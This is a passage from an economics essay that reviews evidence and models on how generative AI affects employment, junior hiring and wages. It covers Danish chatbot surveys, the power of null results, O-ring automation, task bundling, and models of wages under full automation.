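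Studies elsewhere are similarly divided. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites declines among young Swedish workers in exposed occupations, but also work by Fairlie and Wu that finds no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models became available. There is fairly strong evidence that young Americans in exposed white-collar jobs have fallen behind, but weaker evidence that AI caused most of it, and the national gap may be well below 19 per cent.

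### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Most of these studies infer AI use from an occupation's tasks, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers directly. Their late-2024 survey has about 25,000 responses from workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and customer support staff. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They then compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

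Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. An earlier version of the study (2025) ruled out effects above 1 per cent and put average time savings at 3 per cent. The results are the same for people who use chatbots every day and for workplaces that also provide training and their own chatbot.

Between October 2022 and December 2024, the early-career share of employment also fell in Denmark, by about 0.6 percentage points from around 8 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out that encouraging chatbot use lowered the share at a workplace by more than a third of a point. Since 43 per cent of workplaces encourage it, encouragement can explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points, or just under a quarter of the decline.

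This is better evidence about adoption than any comparison of occupations, but the comparison group used AI too. At workplaces with no policy, training or chatbot of their own, 41 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work and 7 per cent used them daily. Encouragement alone raised these shares to 76 and 18 per cent. If encouragement saved an extra 1 per cent of working time and employers cut hours by the full amount, hours would fall by only 1 per cent, which is too small a change for the study to rule out.

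Employers might also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. If firms with and without chatbots both did this, comparing them would not reveal the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this problem, which economists call the "missing intercept". They argue that spillovers to other firms must be small, because adopters should affect those firms only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes. That is a good argument about competition between firms, but it doesn't cover employers who act on what they expect AI to do.

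About 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks. Between 8 and 17 per cent of users had entirely new tasks, depending on whether their employer promoted AI. These included checking AI's output and, for teachers, spotting homework that AI had written. Humlum and Vestergaard could not tell whether any of this produced more for customers, because the company accounts available to them stopped in 2022.

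### How much displacement a null result can rule out

A study that finds no effect is informative only if it would probably have detected an effect if there were one. A study's *statistical power* is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Power depends on the size of the effect relative to the standard error, which measures how much the estimate tends to vary by chance.

Meng and Chen ask how much displacement could have occurred even though American studies found no effect. Surveys show that between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed adults spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI, which saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. As a benchmark, Meng and Chen use the case in which every hour saved reduced employment. If a study can't rule out even this case, it doesn't show that AI hasn't displaced workers.

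One of their tests covers 686 US occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. They estimate that an occupation with one standard deviation more AI use had 0.69 per cent lower employment growth, with a standard error of 0.76. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

−0.69 ± 1.96 × 0.76, or from −2.2% to +0.8%

The interval includes zero, so this is a null result. But it also includes the largest displacement that the reported time savings allow, which would have been an effect of between −1.2 and −1.4 per cent if every saved hour had reduced employment.

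If the true effect were 1.2 to 1.4 per cent, or 1.6 to 1.9 standard errors, a study like this would find a statistically significant result only 36 to 46 per cent of the time. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 per cent, which would require a true effect of about 2.1 per cent.

Meng and Chen also re-estimate two comparisons that use the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. They express the results as the fall in employment per unit of working time spent with AI.

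| Comparison | Largest fall the data allow | Fall if every saved hour cost employment |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab at Yale | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Neither calculation rules out the benchmark, though the Budget Lab comparison comes close. Both assume that the time people spend with AI is proportional to their occupation's exposure, and Meng and Chen chose some of their methods after seeing the results. The benchmark may also be too low, because the surveys rely on workers' reports of how much time AI saves them and so miss chatbots that answer customers without a worker's involvement.

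The occupation test would exclude the benchmark if its standard error fell by 51 to 64 per cent, which would normally take four to eight times as much data. If greater use of AI doubled the time saved, the benchmark effect would also double, to between −2.4 and −2.8 per cent, and the same estimate with the same standard error would exclude it. Null results from 2027 or 2028 could therefore be much more informative than those published so far.

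When Meng and Chen also compare occupations across broad groups, the estimate becomes −2.7 per cent and is clearly different from zero. But the same calculation for 2016 to 2019 gives −1.6 per cent, so the more exposed groups may have been growing more slowly long before ChatGPT, a problem that more data can't fix.

### Pay when the workforce changes

When firms hire fewer juniors, average pay in an occupation can rise even if nobody gets a raise, which makes it a misleading measure of how workers are doing. Suppose a firm employs 50 juniors at $50,000 and 50 seniors at $100,000, so average pay is $75,000. It stops replacing juniors who leave, until 30 remain. Average pay rises 8 per cent, to $81,250. If the firm had also cut everyone's pay by 5 per cent, the average would still have risen by about 3 per cent.

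Gan had AI models rate more than 19,000 task descriptions by whether they involve execution, such as drafting a report, or evaluation, such as judging whether the report is right. White-collar occupations with more execution had slower employment growth but higher pay. Higher demand for these workers should have raised employment as well as pay. Autor and Thompson's theory may explain this result, since it predicts that pay rises and employment falls when machines take over the simpler tasks. The same pattern would also appear if lower-paid people left, and Gan warns that employment and pay both depend on who remains in an occupation.

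Employment grew more slowly in execution-heavy occupations in every period since 2012 that Gan examines, with no break after 2022, so AI is unlikely to have started this pattern. Most of the difference is between broad families of occupations. Comparing occupations within the same family reduces the six-year estimate by about four fifths.

Following the same people avoids much of the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that pay has changed far less than employment. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. But people who stay are not typical of everyone who worked there, and base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are a large part of income in many exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut wages, so a fall in demand may reduce hiring before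 it affects pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay in Denmark and found no advantage for chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools. These users earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users at other workplaces, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so a simple comparison of pay levels is misleading. When asked directly, 97.7 per cent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

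The Danish pay results have a selection problem of their own. The 2024 survey covered only people who still worked in one of the 11 occupations that summer, so it missed anyone who had lost a job in 2023 and moved to another line of work. To check for this, Humlum and Vestergaard used government records to follow everyone employed at these workplaces before chatbots arrived, wherever they went next. These workers' hours did not change either.

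Chatbot users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but there were too few of them to raise the average. People often change occupation for higher pay, so AI may not have caused the faster growth.

IESE Business School (2025) reports that Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín found that wages have declined in the American industries most exposed to AI, especially for junior employees. This result may differ from the payroll data because it compares industries instead of occupations. An industry's average wage can also fall because it employs fewer well-paid people, even if everyone who stays earns the same.

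### Three reasons for a small total

Employment in exposed occupations has changed little overall, and at least three different situations would produce that result. The table applies the one-input model to an occupation in which AI raises the output of each worker who uses it by 20 per cent.

| Situation | Price | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption: a tenth of producers use AI, ε = 0.5 | −2% | +1% | −0.8% |
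| Responsive demand: everyone uses AI, ε = 0.95 | −17% | +19% | −0.9% |
| Offsetting changes: everyone uses AI, ε = 0.5 for half of the services and 1.4 for the other half | −17% | +10% and +29% | −0.6% overall (−9% and +8%) |

Economists can't distinguish these three situations using national employment figures, because the change in each is smaller than 2 per cent, and a change of that size could go undetected even in the Danish study. Their consequences are very different. In the first, employment would be 9 per cent lower once everyone used AI. In the second, the adjustment is already over. In the third, many people have lost their jobs while others have found new ones.

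Data on prices and quantities sold would distinguish the first situation from the other two, and separate figures for each service would distinguish the second from the third. The price and quantity data that Imas has called for would therefore be more useful than another measure of exposure. Revenue alone would not be enough, because at ε = 0.95 it would fall by just under 1 per cent even though customers were buying 19 per cent more.

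An occupation's total employment can also stay the same while firms employ fewer juniors and more seniors, or while firms that use AI grow and their rivals shrink. Stevens found that firms were replacing freelancers with AI, but says demand for people who run AI systems could grow faster than AI replaces other workers.

Limited use of AI is enough to explain the small overall effects in the US. If AI saves about 1.8 per cent of working hours, the one-input model predicts that employment falls by 0.9 per cent at ε = 0.5 and rises by 0.9 per cent at ε = 1.5. Either change would be too small to separate from the effects of the pandemic recovery, higher interest rates and other influences on American employment since 2022. The gap among young workers is large enough to detect, but it mostly concerns whom firms hire. The national figures so far are therefore compatible with almost any plausible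 elasticity of demand.

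## If AI can also do the additional work

However elastic demand is, it creates jobs only if people do some of the extra work. Take the 100 lawyers who each draft ten contracts a week, and suppose AI can do the same work at a hundredth of the cost. It might take over 90 per cent of each contract and leave the rest to a lawyer, or it might do everything. If the price starts at 100 and buyers get the whole saving, a constant elasticity gives:

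| | Price | Contracts and lawyers, ε = 0.5 | Contracts and lawyers, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 and 100 | 1,000 and 100 |
| AI does 90% of each contract | 10.9 | 3,000 and 30 | 27,800 and 278 |
| AI does everything | 1 | 10,000 and none | 1,000,000 and none |

If AI does the whole job, firms employ no lawyers, however elastic demand is. If lawyers still do one task that makes up a tenth of the work, and demand is elastic, their employment almost triples. But that task now accounts for 92 per cent of the cost of a contract, so firms have a strong reason to automate it next.

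### Why the last task can be so valuable

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which every task has to go well. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 to describe production that one weak step can ruin. In such a job, the quality of the whole is the qualities of the individual tasks multiplied together, so an otherwise excellent contract with one fatal clause is worth very little.

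Imas works through the model. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. With the hours split evenly, output is

(ah/n)^n

If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the other n − k tasks, and output becomes

θ^k · (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

For a job with five tasks, and machines exactly as good as the worker used to be, this gives:

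| Tasks automated | Time on each remaining task (before = 1) | Output (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | none | 1.0 |

Output rises because the worker can concentrate on fewer tasks. When a machine takes over only one of the five, output rises even if the machine is just 41 per cent as good as the worker was. But automating the last remaining task would cut output by 80 per cent, because the machine would replace a person who spends the whole day on it. A firm would still do it if the wage it saved were worth more than the lost output.

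The model probably overestimates these gains because it assumes that five times as many hours make the work five times as good. Few negotiations improve that much when a lawyer spends a week on them instead of a day.

In the O-ring model, automating one task changes the return on automating the others, so firms may adopt several tools at once even if AI improves smoothly. A worker's pay could then rise for years before the job disappears in one step. Imas adds that a firm that spends $10 million automating one of a job's 20 tasks still needs the worker, but spending the same amount to automate the last remaining task saves the worker's whole wage. He therefore worries more about America's roughly 3 million truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have at least seven or eight distinct tasks.

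### Which tasks firms can split off

A bottleneck task raises pay if AI makes the rest of the service cheaper or better, buyers respond by wanting more of it, and few other people can do the task. Its value disappears once AI can do it well enough or a firm finds a way to avoid it, as telephone companies did when callers began to dial for themselves. Between these two situations, pay is hard to predict. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation becomes credible, the worker's contribution may be worth more than ever, but the firm also has a better alternative to paying for it.

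*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how costly it is to separate their tasks. In a weak bundle, AI can do one task while a person does the rest, so the job narrows, and workers are worse off if demand is sufficiently inelastic. In a strong bundle, firms can't hand over one task separately, so AI helps the worker do the whole job better, and the worker keeps a share of the revenue.

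Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) lists reasons a job's tasks may stay bundled together. Someone may need to synchronise the tasks, knowledge from one may help with another, or an employer may be able to measure only their joint result. For example, a lawyer who negotiates a deal knows which clauses the other side will fight over. If coordination costs less, firms can give AI more of these tasks and leave workers a reduced job that more people can do, so pay collapses. Garicano cites radiology as an example of a job whose tasks have stayed bundled so far.

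AI can itself make coordination easier, for instance by passing on details that get lost when one person hands a case to another. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that this alone can change which tasks are grouped into a job, even if none of them are automated. He also finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can save the top job but eliminate the less expert one that used to include the automated task. For example, a rule that a qualified lawyer must approve every contract would protect the partner, but it wouldn't give the firm a reason to keep the junior who wrote the drafts.

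### A labour market in which AI applies for jobs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* simulates AI workers competing with people for positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand is 1.5, but by at most 0.7 points when it is 4 or higher, although AI does about a third of the work in both cases. This apparently reassuring result for elastic demand depends on several assumptions.

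Most importantly, AI doesn't fill all the new positions in the simulation. The simulated firms have about 290 positions at the lowest elasticity and 370 at the highest. AI's share of the work implies a little over 100 AI workers in each case, so people get most of the extra positions. A real firm that needed another hundred AI workers could probably rent them the same day. If it did, more elastic demand would mostly add AI workers, as in the last row of the contracts table.

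Each firm also responds to its own elasticity and never takes customers from the others. All 25 firms expand at once, so an elasticity of 4 has to hold for the whole market. That figure is plausible for one firm that undercuts its rivals, but few whole markets are that elastic. Bessen's estimate for cotton in 1810, at the start of its boom, was 2.13.

In the main version, wages are fixed and AI costs 70 per cent as much as a person. At an elasticity of 2, unemployment rises by 4.1 points in this version and by 9.2 points when AI costs the same as a person, because firms then have less reason to expand but AI still fills many of the openings. Each AI worker in the main version also applies to five firms in every period, while people have to search for openings. Cutting this to one application per period barely changes the result when AI and people cost the same. If firms can't add positions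 at all, unemployment rises by 23.7 points.

### Finding other work

Workers in a shrinking occupation can move to whatever buyers now spend their savings on. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) uses farming as its main example. Agriculture employed 80 to 90 per cent of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs under 2 per cent today. Yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher, and labour still receives around two thirds of national income. Food became cheap, and people spent what they saved on things that machines did badly. Similarly, computers do an enormous amount of work, but business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at about 4 per cent of GDP.

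When productivity rises in some industries but not others, a growing share of spending goes to the ones that lag, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm and $4 a pound as corn chips, mainly because people still do much of the transport, processing and shelf-stacking. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) cites a model by Jones and Tonetti in which labour's share of income approaches 100 per cent if some essential tasks always need people.

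If AI can do a whole job without human help, workers elsewhere are better off when demand for its output is inelastic, unless the AI's owners spend their profits on human work. This is the opposite of elasticity's effect in the rest of the demand argument. In the contracts example, spending on contracts falls by 90 per cent at ε = 0.5, which frees money for restaurants and nursing. At ε = 1.5, spending on contracts rises tenfold, and all of it goes to whoever owns the AI.

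New kinds of work may also appear. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller found that most Americans now work in job specialties introduced since 1940. New specialties appeared faster where inventions complemented what an occupation produced, and more slowly where they automated its tasks.

AI might also do the additional work. Korinek and Suh argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that a new job only combines old basic tasks in a new way. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. An AI that can already do every basic task could do a new job as soon as the job appears.

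The best reply is that AI's abilities remain uneven. As long as AI can't do some basic tasks, people can move into jobs built around those tasks, and spending will tend to shift toward them too. According to AI Frontiers, robots are unlikely to be able to insert drips, manage emergency bleeding or change hospital beds any time soon. If they do learn such tasks, moving jobs and shifts in spending will stop protecting workers at about the same time, because both depend on tasks that machines can't do.

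### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

Full automation would raise output but reduce labour's share of it, so wages could rise or fall, as *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out. If labour's share fell from 60 to 3 per cent, average wages would halve if output rose tenfold, but grow by half if output rose thirtyfold.

The most common argument that people would still earn something relies on comparative advantage, the principle that explains why a rich country trades with a poor one that is worse at making everything. Benzell and Fradkin apply it to AI in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Suppose an hour on a computer chip can produce 100 contracts or 50 treatment plans, and a person can draft two contracts in an hour. If the person drafts those two contracts, they free 0.02 hours of chip time, enough to produce one treatment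 plan. The person's hour is therefore worth one treatment plan, even though AI is far better at both jobs.

By this argument, wages would be positive but might be too low to live on. The person can earn up to $40 an hour if an hour on the chip costs $2,000, but only up to 40 cents if it costs $20.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a model of artificial general intelligence (AGI) around this limit. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with computing power. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as energy and food production, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Even if people specialised in some of the bottlenecks, there would be too few workers to keep up with a growing economy, so AI ends up doing part of every bottleneck task.

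Autor gives a simplified version of the change. While people do bottleneck work, output depends on computing power Q and labour L multiplied together, and a worker's contribution is

αY / L

where α is labour's share and Y is output. If output doubles, so does the wage. Once AI can do everything, output is A(Q + κL), where A is the output from one unit of computing power and κ is the computing power needed to replace one worker. The worker's contribution is then Aκ, however large the economy becomes.

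Computing power could remain scarce for some time after the first AGI. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers perform about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to match 8 billion brains. But AI may need less computing power than a brain to replace a worker. A computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while Korinek and Suh estimate that the brain uses the equivalent of billions of operations to do the same.

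### Would workers be better off than before?

Restrepo argues that in a competitive market, AGI can't push total wages below their old level. If workers as a group earned less than before, they could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. Some workers may still lose a great deal. The pay of people with a particular skill can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do.

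Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain of this. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation at all, but workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose some of those gains. His argument also assumes that employers pay workers what they contribute, which might not last if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. A zone without AI would also have to outbid AI companies for scarce resources such as land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, but replies that AGI would expand the supply of such resources and that the total of wages and land income would still rise. Workers who own no land could still be worse off.

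Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will grow fast enough for full automation to arrive soon. One of their examples was ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI at the time scored 16 per cent and the average person 62, but later models have scored far above 16 per cent. Their other argument, that chips are improving more slowly than before, doesn't depend on that test.

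The strongest case for rising wages is that AI could also do science. In Restrepo's model, better technology makes every hour of human work more productive, even if AI invented the technology. If computing power grows by 30 per cent a year and technology by 10 per cent, output grows by 40 per cent and wages by 10 per cent. Workers would get richer quickly, but their share of total income would fall towards zero.

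### Wages can fall before AI does everything

Korinek and Suh show that wages could collapse while people are still essential to production. In their model, production needs many tasks, and machines can do a growing share of them. At first, automation raises wages because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, wages fall because too many people compete for the few tasks left. If there are K units of machines for every worker, labour stops being scarce once machines can do a share K/(1 + K) of the tasks, and a worker then earns no more than one unit of machines does.

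With ten units of machines per worker and tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, their wage equation gives:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage (no automation = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
| 87% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

Wages rise as AI takes over the first 80 per cent of tasks, but most of the gain disappears between 82 and 90 per cent, while at least a tenth of the tasks still need people. A forecast extrapolated from the first 80 per cent would miss this fall.

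Investment can delay or reverse the fall in wages, because more machines per worker make labour scarce again. The outcome therefore depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In the simulation, if AI takes over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. If AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, wages collapse and begin to recover around the ninth year.

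The recovery depends on being able to build enough machines. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals, which receives a tenth of income, labour eventually stops being scarce even if some tasks always remain human. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a similar race near full automation, in which labour income disappears only if human-only work shrinks faster than better tools and a more productive economy raise its value.

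Automated research can make wages grow again in Korinek and Suh's model too. A government could also protect wages by slowing automation, but in their simulation the economy then eventually loses almost all of the output that full automation would have produced.

### Work that buyers want a person to do

Some services are valuable because a person provides them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since a machine that runs faster than a sprinter doesn't make the race less interesting. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that society may reserve for people even when machines could do them. Garicano expects jobs based on authority and relationships to keep a double-digit share of work. People often share what they know only with someone they trust, someone has to be liable for mistakes, and people who can't judge a decision want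 to see that the process was fair.

Services that only humans can provide could support high wages even if they were a small part of the economy. Suppose output grows tenfold and people spend 10 per cent of their income on these services. If all of that money went to the workers providing them, those workers would together earn as much as today's entire national income, or about one and a half times what all American workers earn now.

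Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if AI's work were sufficiently better. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better medical care because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh add that leaving court cases to human judges may become indefensible if AI is demonstrably fairer, and that customers may eventually be unable to tell a robot from a person.

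These objections are strong for medicine and law, where people mainly want a good result, but weaker for sport and live music, where the performer is much of what the audience pays for. However, audiences mostly follow a few stars, so high spending on human performers wouldn't by itself provide a living for the millions of people who used to draft contracts or answer calls.
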